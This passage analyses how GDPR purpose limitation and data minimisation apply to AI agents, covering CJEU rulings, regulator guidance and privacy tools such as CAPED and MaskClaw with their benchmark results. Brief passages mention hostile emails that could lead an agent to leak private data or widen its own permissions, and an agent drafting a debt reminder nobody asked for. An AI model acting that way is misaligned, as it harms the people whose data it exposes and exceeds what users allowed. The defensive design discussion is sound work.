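Article 5(1)(b) requires controllers to have specified, explicit and legitimate purposes for collecting personal data, and bans later use that is incompatible with those purposes. The main ruling on both rules is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). It requires the controller to identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and to state them clearly.

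An agent's provider collects data each time the agent reads something new, so the provider needs a purpose before each read. The plumber, landlord and sister tasks easily meet this condition because the user's request supplies the purpose. A purpose such as "providing a personal assistant" is much weaker. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail.

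The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, updated in March 2026, is less strict about form. If an organisation uses data only for an obvious purpose that people already know about, the ICO accepts that as the specified purpose. The purpose of the plumber search is obvious to the user who asked for it, but the Plummers do not know the search is happening.

### Digi's forgotten database

In April 2018, after a server failure, the Hungarian internet and television company Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but kept the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and told the company. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi about €248,000 for keeping the data for nearly 18 months without a purpose.

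The CJEU held that making the copy was "further processing", since the term covers anything a controller does with data after first collecting it. This did not make the copy unlawful, because customers had given Digi their data to get a service, errors in the database could disrupt that service, and customers would expect the company to fix them. But the court held that Digi should have deleted the copy after the tests, and it dismissed as irrelevant the company's excuse that it had forgotten.

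A provider that copies the landlord chat to a virtual machine to export it is in much the same position. The temporary copy serves the task, but if it's still there a year later because nobody wrote the code to delete it, the provider can't defend itself by calling this an oversight.

### The compatibility test

The question of compatibility arises only if the new purpose differs from the original one. The controller can then go ahead if the person consents or a law authorises the new use. Otherwise Article 6(4) requires it to consider at least five factors:

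- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, and in particular whether it includes special category data
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

According to the CJEU, these factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and they protect people's legitimate expectations. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) describe a framework that permits changes of purpose under narrow conditions.

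Suppose the provider still has the landlord chat when the deposit dispute ends. The user then asks the agent to write to the landlord for a reference that a new landlord wants to see. The provider also wants to use the chat to personalise advertising and train a model. The factors apply to these three uses roughly as follows.

| Factor | Letter asking for a reference | Personalised advertising | Training a model |
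|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the dispute | Close, because it concerns the same tenancy | None | Weak, because training improves the product generally |
| Context | The landlord expects the tenant to write to him about the tenancy | The landlord wrote to a tenant and has no relationship with the provider | The same |
| Nature of the data | Mostly ordinary, if the letter leaves out the flatmate | Money troubles, perhaps health | The same, and hard to remove from free text |
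| Consequences | The landlord receives a letter | The provider builds a profile from private remarks | The model might later reproduce a passage |
| Safeguards | The user checks the draft | Few that leave the data useful for advertising | Filtering and removing names help somewhat |
| Likely result | Compatible | Incompatible | Incompatible |

If the letter had been a further demand for the deposit, the purpose would have been the same and the provider wouldn't have needed the test. The answer for the reference letter also assumes that the provider had a good reason to keep the chat. It could have deleted its copy after the dispute and had the agent read the chat again on the user's phone, with the new request supplying the purpose. But a second search might expose other people's messages again, so deleting everything isn't always the more private choice.

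Using data for advertising is comparable to an example in the ICO's guidance, in which a doctor gives a list of patients to a spouse who runs a travel agency, so that the agency can offer holidays to those who need to recuperate. Even if the patients would enjoy the holidays, the doctor doesn't have their names for that purpose. Similarly, someone who tells a landlord that the rent will be late isn't sharing that information to receive advertisements for loans.

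A provider that tried to avoid the test by listing advertising among its original purposes would need a lawful basis for advertising from the start. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect the operator to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. The landlord, who may not use the provider's products at all, has even less reason to expect such use.

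Training is the least certain of the three. Article 5(1)(b) treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the controller has suitable safeguards, and a provider might describe training as one or the other. That description would fit a study of how tenants write to landlords better than a general-purpose commercial model. Recital 162 also requires that the result of statistical processing not be personal data, but language models can repeat parts of their training text.

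### The British version

Section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote this part of the law in Britain. The changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Data (Use and Access) Act*. The five factors are nearly the same and are now in a new Article 8A, but other changes matter for agents.

The original purpose is now expressly the one for which "the controller collected the data", whether from the person concerned or from another source. For the landlord chat, this is the provider's purpose in reading it, and the landlord's reason for writing counts only as context.

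Compatibility also doesn't make a new use lawful by itself. In the EU, recital 50 of the GDPR suggests that a compatible use needs no separate lawful basis, but a British controller must always identify one. Freeths' *Purpose limitation reimagined* calls compatibility and lawful basis "independent gates". Special category data must also satisfy Article 9.

The rule is stricter for data that a controller collected with consent, because the person agreed to one purpose and not to others. The ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* explains that the controller can't use the five factors to justify a new purpose for such data. The controller generally has to ask for consent again, apart from exceptions such as preventing crime or responding to an emergency. A provider that asks for consent to read a mailbox is therefore less free to reuse the mail than one that relies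 on its contract with the user.

### The Irish regulator and training on private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, that several companies had intended to train AI models on data from private message services, obtained through people's use of agents or similar tools. After talks with the regulator, the companies committed not to do so.

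The regulator called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and "not compliant with the GDPR". It was concerned that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know about the agent or that it may process what they wrote. It didn't specify which article the training would break. It may have meant purpose limitation, but its objection to intrusion would fit the balancing step of legitimate interests just as well.

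The statement doesn't name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* also notes. Meta launched Muse in the EU three days later, but that doesn't prove Meta was one of them.

| Matter | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training on email and direct messages | The companies that had planned it have committed not to do it |
| Training on special category data | Several companies have committed not to use it, and talks continue |
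| Training on other personal data | The regulator is still assessing it, and reminds people that they can opt out |
| Other data protection issues with agents | The regulator is still assessing them with other European authorities |

The commitments therefore don't cover much of an agent's ordinary work. An agent may still read the landlord chat to do a task, and it is unclear from the statement whether the provider may remember the chat or use it for advertising. Contacts, calendars and photos may not count as "private communications". It is also unclear whether the commitments cover a conversation in which the user asks the agent to summarise the landlord's messages. A company might class the summary as part of the user's chat with the agent, but it contains what the landlord wrote, so training on it would defeat much of the commitment's purpose.

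It is also unclear where the promise applies. Telecompaper describes it as covering Europe, but the Irish regulator is the lead authority for the EU and three neighbouring countries, not for Britain. A woman in Dublin who writes to a friend in New York also can't tell from the statement whether the friend's agent may pass her message on for training.

The commitments appear to come from the regulator's supervision work, which the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes as voluntary and separate from its formal inquiries. They aren't a formal decision, and they came with no fine. Supervision can change a product before a model is trained on anyone's messages, while a fine three years later comes too late to prevent that. But outsiders can't read the commitments or check that the companies keep them. The Data Protection Commission has promised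 to make sure the companies comply and to take further action if necessary.

Regulators haven't ruled out training on personal data altogether. In July the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on collecting public web pages to train generative AI. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* reports that safeguards such as filtering, opt-out tools and measures against memorisation make such training much more likely to be lawful. But a person who posts on a public forum can at least expect strangers to read the post, whereas the flatmate was writing to a friend.

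### Why agents strain the rule

The landlord task has a clear beginning and end, but many requests to agents don't. A user might say "sort out my move", which could involve reading the landlord chat, the removal company's quotes, a bank balance and messages from friends with vans. Reading each of these plausibly serves the move, so hardly any later use of the data would be incompatible with that purpose.

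The agent also chooses its sub-tasks as it works. Searching the messages for "boiler" is a step towards finding the plumber and doesn't need a purpose of its own. But if the agent finds the flatmate's message about late rent during that search and drafts a payment reminder, it has started using the message to collect a debt, which the user never asked for. In its January 2026 report, the ICO warned that future agents may repurpose information in ways that neither their developers nor the people concerned expect.

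An agent's memory carries data from one purpose to the next even when each task is narrow. Developers want this, and MyPhoneBench tests whether an agent can use a preference it saved earlier. A saved preference for morning appointments is fairly harmless, but the same memory might also hold a record of the flatmate's asthma, the sister's address and the landlord's bank details, all available to any later task.

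Inside Privacy's summary of guidelines from the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, distinguishes between an agent's short-term context, long-term stores and technical logs, each of which raises its own data protection issues. Keeping data "just in case" or to "optimize performance" can conflict with purpose limitation. An agent that serves several activities also risks using data from one for the purposes of another, so the AEPD discusses keeping the data for each activity separate.

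The ICO wants companies to specify a purpose for each stage of processing, both while they develop an agent and while it operates. A provider would then state separately why it reads a message for a task, why it keeps facts in memory, why it keeps logs and why it trains models. This stops a company from using the purpose of completing a task to justify training models. It doesn't settle how narrowly the company must define the task's purpose, which is the difficulty with a request such as "sort out my move".

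### Is the law mismatched to agents?

The National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) argues that AI agents and the GDPR are fundamentally mismatched. The GDPR assumes that a human controller decides beforehand what data to collect and why, but an agent with an open-ended goal works out its steps, and what data is relevant, while it runs. Nobody can therefore honestly declare the purposes in advance. The article also argues that agents constantly repurpose data and can't pause mid-task to carry out an Article 6(4) assessment. In its example, an agent begins by counting steps from a fitness tracker and later infers burnout or a heart condition.

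The first half of the argument fails because Article 5 requires a controller to specify the purpose of its processing, but not every step involved. Similarly, a human assistant asked to find a plumber knows the purpose of the search without knowing which drawer the number is in. Beduschi's description of agents as tools supports this, since the people who deploy a tool can say what it is for.

The fitness tracker is a better objection. Inferring a heart condition from a step count is a new use of the data, and it creates health data without any request from the user. But the provider can assess such uses before launch instead of in the middle of a task. It can decide that an agent for counting steps may not draw conclusions about health, just as Digi could have decided in advance when to delete its test database. The provider can't foresee every combination of data, so it needs a default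 for the cases it missed. Blocking them is safer but makes the agent less useful.

According to the National Law Review, defenders of the existing law reply that a provider can satisfy the rule by declaring a broad operational objective at the outset. This is a poor defence, because a purpose that broad stops the compatibility test from restricting anything. Sceptics can also point to platforms that rewrote their privacy policies to allow AI training by default.

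A more convincing reply is to define a narrow purpose for each task. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber recommends writing down in advance which data an agent may access, which outside services it may call and when a person must step in. An agent that handles a support request might get only the customer's contact details and recent transactions. This works well for a company whose agent does one job. It is harder for a general-purpose consumer agent, because the provider doesn't know the tasks in advance. The provider could still set rules for common types of task, and ask the user when a request fits none of them.

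### Tying data to a purpose in software

Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute, thinks that agents need enforceable controls rather than a new theory of privacy. Navaie, in *From Rights to Runtime*, proposes a gate that checks every call an agent makes to an outside tool. In the example, an agent planning a trip wants to send data to a hotel's booking system. The gate works as follows:

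1. It looks for a rule that matches both the purpose, "trip planning", and the destination, the hotel system. If there isn't one, it blocks the call.
2. It checks the region. The rule permits only the EU, so it blocks a call to anywhere else.
3. It compares the data with the rule, which allows the city, dates and room type. A passport number is on a separate list of items to remove. If the call contains anything on neither list, such as a friend's phone number, the gate blocks it.
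4. It removes the passport number, if there is one, and sends the rest.

The gate records each decision, so the provider can later show why data was released. An Article 6(4) assessment would take place when someone writes the rules, and the software would only apply those rules. Assessing compatibility in advance answers the objection that an agent can't pause to do so during a task.

Navaie treats memory similarly. Memory that lasts beyond one task is off by default, and each stored item is labelled with its purpose and an expiry date, such as "trip planning, 30 days". With labels like these, the agent could use the landlord chat for a letter about the tenancy but not to choose a new flatmate. When the user deletes an item, it must also be deleted from transcripts, summaries, search indexes and outside companies' copies. Deletion from backups takes longer, and the software confirms the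 deletion only after the other systems have reported back.

All this takes time and money. The checks slow each call, and deleting data across many systems is hard to do reliably. A gate that fails can block legitimate work or let forbidden data through. Navaie's article is an opinion piece with sample code and no test results, so it doesn't show how often either would happen.

The hotel example is also an easy case, because a booking form has separate fields. A letter to the landlord is a single block of text, and a gate that checks only field names would pass it even if it mentioned the flatmate's asthma. The gate can also apply the wrong rule if the language model generates the purpose label and gets it wrong. It would be safer to set the label from the user's request before the loop starts, but that wouldn't work for an OpenAI dot acting without a request.

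A gate on outgoing calls can't prevent a provider from training on copies it already holds, because those copies don't pass through the gate. Labels on stored data would help only if the provider's training software followed them. The encrypted version of Muse that Meta has promised would better protect data that stays on the virtual machine, but it wouldn't cover text sent off the machine for the model to process.

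## Data minimisation: how much an agent may read, and the tools that limit it

Data minimisation limits how much an agent may read, while purpose limitation covers what the provider may do with messages the agent has already read. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing.

"Adequate" sets a lower limit. Before correcting the address of the user's sister Anna, an agent has to read enough to tell her apart from a former colleague with the same name. "Relevant" requires a link to the task, and the flatmate's asthma has no link to finding a plumber. "Limited to what is necessary" sets the upper limit, and it causes most disputes.

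### What the courts mean by "necessary"

Data can be useful without being necessary. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the CJEU held that processing is necessary for a legitimate interest only if less intrusive means couldn't achieve the same aim just as effectively. It linked this test to data minimisation and applied a similar test to processing based on a contract. The court doubted that a social network needs to personalise content, because Meta could offer an equivalent service without personalisation.

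*Mousse* (C-394/23, January 2025) concerned a single item of data, the customer's title. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", mainly so that it could address them in the customary way. The court held that a greeting without a title would do. It also held that the company couldn't justify asking every customer, including people travelling by day, on the ground that some night trains have carriages reserved for passengers of one gender. A provider that uploaded every user's address book because a few requests need a wide search would be making the same mistake.

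The court also held in *Mousse* that a customer's right to object has no bearing on whether the processing is necessary. A provider therefore can't defend reading the sister's messages by pointing out that she could have objected.

In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the EU Court of Justice held that data minimisation bars a social network from using all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. An agent that draws on a user's entire mail history for every task has a similar problem, although helping the user is an easier purpose to defend than advertising.

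### A search or the whole address book

In the plumber task, the agent can find the number just as well by searching the contacts as by reading all 412 entries. The full read is therefore unnecessary, even if the agent deletes the copy afterwards.

The comparison is closer if the user saved the plumber as "Dave", with the note "fixed the boiler". A search for "plum" would miss him, while a model that read every entry would probably find him. The provider could then argue that the search is less effective and so doesn't count as an alternative. But the agent could search the notes for "boiler", ask the user for a name, or have software on the phone go through the entries and send only the likely matches. The provider has to compare the full upload with the best of these options.

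In practice this favours starting with a narrow read and widening it only if it fails.

| Task | A defensible first read | What could justify reading more |
|---|---|---|
| Find the plumber's number | Contacts that match "plumber" or "plumbing" | No match, after which the agent asks before searching messages |
| Save the landlord chat | The chat with the landlord for the period in dispute | An older promise about the deposit, or a complaint that the file lacks context |
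| Correct the sister's address | The entries called Anna | Little, because asking the user which Anna is quicker than reading messages |

### Data protection by design and by default

Article 25 requires controllers to design their products to minimise data. They must build suitable safeguards into the processing, both when planning it and while carrying it out. Which safeguards are suitable depends on the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people. The default settings must also limit the amount of data, the extent of the processing, how long the controller stores the data and who can access it to what each specific purpose needs.

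An agent with access to a whole mailbox might open only one message, so a broad permission doesn't in itself mean excessive reading. But Article 25 covers the accessibility of data as well as its use, so a provider that asks for the whole mailbox by default needs a reason. Users can choose wider settings, but the agent may still read only what the task needs, because minimisation applies even to processing that someone has agreed to.

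In November 2022, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million for breaching Article 25 with tools that matched the phone numbers in a user's contacts to Facebook and Instagram accounts. Outsiders had submitted huge quantities of numbers to the tools and collected details of about 533 million people. The tools produced matches as intended, but Meta's design let outsiders make far too many of them.

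The Spanish authority, the AEPD, applies Article 25 to every stage of an agent's work, from what it perceives to what it remembers and does. The AEPD uses the example of an agent that answers email to show how finely access to data can be divided. The step that checks a reply's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the reply needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text.

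### The industry's objection

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025) argues that regulators shouldn't read minimisation as an order to use less data "at the expense of effectiveness or utility". CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, funded in part by more than 85 companies. It says that one item of data can be excessive while a very large dataset can be justified. It cites a paper in which the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein accept large datasets where a developer needs them to stop an AI system from producing biased results.

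That argument is about training, where nobody knows in advance which examples will matter. It is much weaker for an agent looking up a phone number. CIPL itself expects systems in use to process less data than systems in training, and it suggests running them on the user's device. In its few lines on agents, it concedes that software choosing its own data poses "particular challenges" for minimisation.

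CIPL also defines necessity more strictly than its slogan suggests. It accepts that processing isn't necessary if it is merely useful or if a less intrusive method would achieve the objective. But a chart in the same paper would allow additional data whenever the benefit outweighs the risk. Under that rule, an agent could read every message on the phone as long as this improved its answers and nothing leaked. The CJEU's cases support the stricter definition.

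One of CIPL's own examples is an argument against letting an agent read all of a user's contacts. France's regulator refused to let a pharmaceutical company process the records of all active patients at the centres taking part in a prostate cancer study, because most of those patients didn't have the disease. Similarly, an agent that reads a whole address book to find a plumber mostly processes the data of people who aren't plumbers.

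CIPL's proposed five-step test of necessity includes asking whether more data keeps improving the result. In the plumber example, the improvement stops after one entry. For "help me with my life" it may never stop, so usefulness and minimisation conflict. Under the law, necessity is judged task by task, which makes a general assistant somewhat worse at offering unrequested help. This will annoy people who bought the assistant for that help, but the limit also protects the people who sent them messages and didn't choose the assistant.

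### What regulators recommend

Regulators want narrow access from the start. In an example from the AEPD, an organisation needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list, which exposes every guest, or ask the organiser about that one name. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, might even confirm the answer without revealing anyone's entry. The AEPD notes that a human assistant would face the same choice, so the exposure depends more on the design and the instructions than on the AI.

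The AEPD's other measures include:

- filtering the data that passes between an agent's steps, for example with a small language model that removes personal details
- a list of approved services for each kind of processing, so that an agent looking up regulations in an internal library has no web access
- memory that users can switch off, which the AEPD distinguishes from merely telling the agent to ignore what it has stored
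- human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion or sending a message

The AEPD also adapts a security guideline called the "Rule of 2". An agent that answers email might read messages from strangers, have unrestricted access to private data and send replies unsupervised. A hostile email could then extract the private data, so the AEPD would not allow all three together. Restricting access to private data also serves data minimisation. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum, and an agent that meets it can still read more personal data than it needs.

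Agents could sometimes reduce exposure. The AEPD suggests that an agent might use the sensitive data a task requires without showing it to staff, or query a service directly instead of visiting a website that tracks its visitors. The flatmate may be better off if software extracts the deposit messages than if a curious friend scrolls through the whole chat, as long as the software keeps nothing.

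The AEPD wrote for organisations, but Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD (2026), also addresses individuals who process personal data with an agent. In its August 2026 guidance, it advises both groups to "ringfence" the information an agent may reach for a specific purpose, and not to collect data merely because it might be useful later. They should grant only the access the task needs, avoid administrator rights and set maximum retention periods. For most private users this is advice rather than a legal duty, because Hong Kong's privacy law largely exempts data that people hold for household affairs.

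Israel's Privacy Protection Authority (2026) published *Recommendations for the Public on the Personal Use of AI Agents* on 9 July. The law firm Gornitzky (2026) notes that the document covers only personal use, but argues that its points apply even more strongly to organisations. Dobrovitsky (2026), on the news site ynet, reports the document's main example, in which a user asks an agent to sort email into folders. The user wants to sort only mail received in the past two years, since starting a master's degree, but the agent can analyse everything from the 15 years since the account was opened, including sent mail and drafts.

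If the mail had arrived at a steady rate, about 87% of it would be too old for the task. According to Dobrovitsky, agents get more data than they need because of broad connection settings, unnecessary permissions and a failure to filter the data beforehand.

Advice to users helps only if the product lets them follow it. Someone who follows the Israeli recommendations can refuse to connect a mailbox, but can't restrict the connection to two years if neither the email service nor the agent has such a setting. Article 25 makes the controller responsible for providing such limits.

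### California's rule

California requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Under the state's regulations, the purpose depends largely on what the person would reasonably expect. In one of the regulations' examples, which is similar to the plumber task, an app asks for a contact list so that a user can call one particular person. The user probably expects the app to use the list only for that call.

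California's "reasonably necessary" standard gives a company more room than the CJEU does, though the minimum information needed for the purpose is also relevant under the regulations. The rule protects California residents whether or not they are the company's customers, so the expectations of a user's flatmate could count. According to CIPL's survey, many other states measure necessity against the purposes the company has disclosed, so a company with a broad privacy policy can justify collecting more. Maryland is stricter and ties collection to the product or service the consumer requested.

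### Permissions that are narrow and expire

The simplest tool is a permission that covers one task and then ends. For the Israeli mailbox example it could work like this:

1. The user asks the agent to sort two years of incoming mail.
2. The software turns the request into a rule, which allows the agent to read and label messages in the inbox from the past two years, but not to send or delete anything.
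3. The user checks the rule. This matters because a model that wrote its own rule could get it wrong, or a hostile email could talk it into a wider one.
4. A gate like the one Navaie proposes refuses any call to the mailbox that falls outside the rule.
5. When the job is done, or after a day at most, the software cancels the access and deletes the working copies.

Email services support only part of this. Gmail's standard permissions separate reading from sending, and one reveals only details such as the sender and subject. None limits access by date, so the agent provider's software has to apply the two-year limit. Apple's folder permissions on the Mac are a more reliable limit because the operating system enforces them.

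Token expiry also gives only limited protection. The token that opens an account often lasts about an hour, but the service usually issues a second, longer-lived token that the agent can exchange for new ones without asking the user. Expiry mainly limits the damage if someone steals a short-lived token. To end an agent's access after a task, the software has to cancel the longer-lived token as well.

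A permission can also be too narrow. If the university sent its admission letter 25 months ago, the agent won't find it and has to ask. That takes the user a few seconds, whereas the wider permission exposes 13 more years of other people's messages.

### Processing on the device

Local processing lets software read widely without giving a company the data. If the user wanted an appointment with the plumber, software on the phone could search the address book and calendar, then send a remote model only the plumber's entry and the user's free times.

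A local model also handles the case of Dave the plumber. It can read all 412 entries, find the note about the boiler and pass on only one name. The model still reads every entry, but the provider doesn't receive the full list.

Phones have less computing power than data centres, so a local model is usually slower or less capable. It also can't filter mail that a cloud agent such as Muse reads through a connector. A similar filter could run on the agent's virtual machine before any text reached the model. That would reduce how much text ends up in the model's input and logs, but the unfiltered mail would already be on the provider's hardware.

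### Masking the screen before upload

An agent that works from screenshots needs a different kind of filter. CAPED, which Shen and colleagues published in June 2026, covers parts of each image before the remote model gets it. In the plumber task, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A small local model reads the request and lists what the task needs, in the form of an app, a subject and a type (contacts, plumber, person). It also replaces names in the request with placeholders, because the request may itself be private.
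2. For each screenshot, CAPED identifies the open app and applies a default. It leaves everything visible in a settings screen, covers images in a photo gallery, and covers both text and images in contacts or messages.
3. It divides the screen into pieces of text, icons and images.
4. It uncovers the pieces that match the list. Text has to contain the subject or be close to it in meaning. For images, a local model checks whether the picture shows the subject or is a button.
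5. It sends the edited screenshot to the remote agent, whose output is the next tap.

Shen and colleagues ran their 28 tasks under five conditions and compared how many of the planted facts, by weight, leaked in successful runs.

| Protection | Tasks fully completed | Weighted leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 28 | 0.766 |
| Replacing names and other private text | 24 of 28 | 0.752 |
| CAPED | 25 of 28 | 0.268 |
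| CAPED without step 4's check of individual items | 21 of 28 | 0.124 |
| CAPED without step 1's list of needs | 9 of 28 | 0.028 |

Replacing only private text barely reduced leakage, because photos, icons and product recommendations revealed the same facts. In the last row, CAPED had no information about the task and covered so much that the agent usually failed. Its low leakage figure comes from the nine tasks the agent completed, which shows how privacy scores can mislead when most tasks fail.

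CAPED reduced leakage by 65% without lowering completion on these tasks, but it did lower completion in a larger test. On 116 ordinary Android tasks, the agent completed 77 (66.4%) without protection and 64 (55.2%) with it. Shen and colleagues examined the 19 tasks that only the unprotected agent completed. They blamed CAPED for seven and attributed the rest to faults in the test environment or failures that the agent could recover from on another run. CAPED rarely caused a failure by covering a button the agent needed. More often, the altered image led the agent to take a different route and run out of steps. The agent was a fairly small open model, GUI-Owl-7B, and a stronger one might cope better.

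CAPED was less effective in real apps. In Gmail, Drive and Photos, where needed and private items appear close together, leakage fell only about a fifth, from 0.433 to 0.347, and the agent completed seven of nine tasks instead of eight. CAPED also has to uncover much more when a request is vague, because "find my latest receipt" gives it no name to match. Its list of needs can't express conditions such as "the second newest file" or "not Alice" either.

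The masking added about 2.3 seconds to each step, plus nearly six seconds at the start of a task. Shen and colleagues measured this on a computer, with a server running the heavier models, so they don't know how fast CAPED would run on a phone or how much battery it would use.

### Can agents work with masked screens?

GUIGuard-Bench, first published in January 2026, compares how masking affects different models' planning. Wang and colleagues replayed recorded tasks and had seven models plan the next step twice, once from the original screenshot and once from a masked version. GPT-5 then scored how closely the two plans agreed in meaning on a scale from 0 to 4, with 3 as the passing mark.

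No model reached 3 overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest with 2.83, just ahead of GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GUI-Owl-7B scored 1.78 and another small phone agent 0.55. Scores were mostly lower on desktop screens than on Android. The general models seem able to guess what a covered area contained from the surrounding layout, which the specialised agents do badly.

The masking method mattered less than the model. Covering random blocks within the private areas preserved plans best, averaging 2.11, but left more of the data readable. Solid black boxes averaged 1.97, and replacing the text averaged 1.79. Masking also made it harder for the models to find the right place to tap. On 970 Android screenshots, black boxes reduced Gemini's accuracy from 98% to 78% and Claude's from 97% to 71%.

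These scores don't measure how many tasks an agent would finish, because a different plan can still work and a plan that matches the original can repeat its mistake. The test is also harsh in that the masks could cover private details the task needed, but generous in that it uses people's labels of what is private. A working product would have to rely on a model, and models rarely get all those labels right.

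Wang and colleagues also ran a live test. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, task success dropped sharply when the system covered everything private, and stayed low even when it tried to leave visible what the task needed.

### Allow, mask or ask

*MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which can also stop to ask the user. It runs on the user's device or on a server the user's organisation controls. The software extracts the text of a screen and looks up stored rules about the app, the recipient and the kind of data, since the same number might be routine on an expenses form and private as a bank balance. Then it allows the screenshot, masks parts of it or asks the user. A specific rule overrides a general one, and if the rules conflict over what to do, asking takes priority over masking and masking over allowing.

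Zhao and colleagues tested it in May 2026 on 832 reconstructed screens, built around three fictional people who work in healthcare, online sales and an office. The correct response was to mask in 438 cases, allow in 314 and ask in 80.

| Method | Right decisions | Share of "ask" cases it caught | Unmasked screens it uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskClaw | 71.7% | 37.7% | None |
| Matching known patterns, such as card numbers | 55.7% | None | None |
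| A cloud model given the full context | 16.6% | 97.1% | All |

Pattern matching scored barely higher than the 52.6% a program would have got by always answering "mask". The cloud model asked about nearly everything, but only after it had received the screen. MaskClaw's advantage depends on its stored rules; without them, it got 53.3% right. The researchers invented the people and wrote the expected answers, so it isn't clear how well rules for real users would work.

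MaskClaw failed to mask 19.6% of the screens that needed it, though some of those failures were harmless because the figure includes cases where it asked a question instead. More worryingly, it failed to ask in about 50 of the 80 cases that called for a question. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether an agent could finish its tasks using the masked screens.

MaskClaw can also turn a user's corrections into new rules, which could reduce repeated questions. But a rule that reads well may still work badly. In the test scenario about large money transfers, 52% of the candidate rules passed a check of their text, while only 12% passed a check of how an agent would carry them out.

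### Would these tools satisfy the law?

Article 25 requires appropriate measures, and a masking tool that misses some data could still be one. A provider probably doesn't have to install a research prototype that has never run on a phone. But narrow searches, date limits and memory that is off by default are ordinary engineering, and a provider that left them out would find it hard to argue that they were beyond the state of the art.

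Masking raises a harder problem under the CJEU's test, because the less intrusive method has to work just as effectively. A provider could argue that masking is less effective because it cut the number of completed tasks from 77 to 64. That would justify unmasked screens for the tasks that masking causes to fail, but not for the rest. The agent could start with masking on and ask to remove it if it gets stuck.

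CAPED's default for unfamiliar apps is a clearer defect. It leaves the whole screen visible, which keeps agents working, but under Article 25 the default should be the opposite. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this choice doesn't favour privacy and that a stricter default would make CAPED wrongly cover more items and ask more questions.

Every masking tool also has to select the relevant data before anyone fully understands the task. If the user's plumber is in the contacts only as "Dave", a filter that searches for plumbers will mask his entry, and it may also mask the message that shows he is the plumber. A more capable local model would make fewer such mistakes, but a phone that could run a model good enough to understand the whole task might not need the remote model.

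Asking the user seems to solve this, but it interrupts them. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, about one screen in ten called for a question. At that rate, an agent would ask roughly one question per phone task in PriMobiBench, where the tasks averaged 11 screenshots. The real rate is probably lower because Zhao and colleagues' benchmark concentrates on private screens. But Meta's executives already say that people approve by reflex when agents ask too often. CAPED similarly lets the agent ask to see a covered area, but in the tests software approved the few requests automatically. Nobody has measured how carefully real users would answer.

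Asking the user for permission has limited legal effect. If the agent asks to see the screen and the user taps "yes", the Plummers' details are no more necessary than before, and the user can't consent for them. A question about the task would be more useful: "There's no plumber in your contacts. Shall I search your messages from the past year for 'boiler'?" If the user agrees, the search becomes part of the task, so the provider can better argue that reading those messages is necessary. The user also learns which messages the agent is about to read, and may remember the plumber's name.
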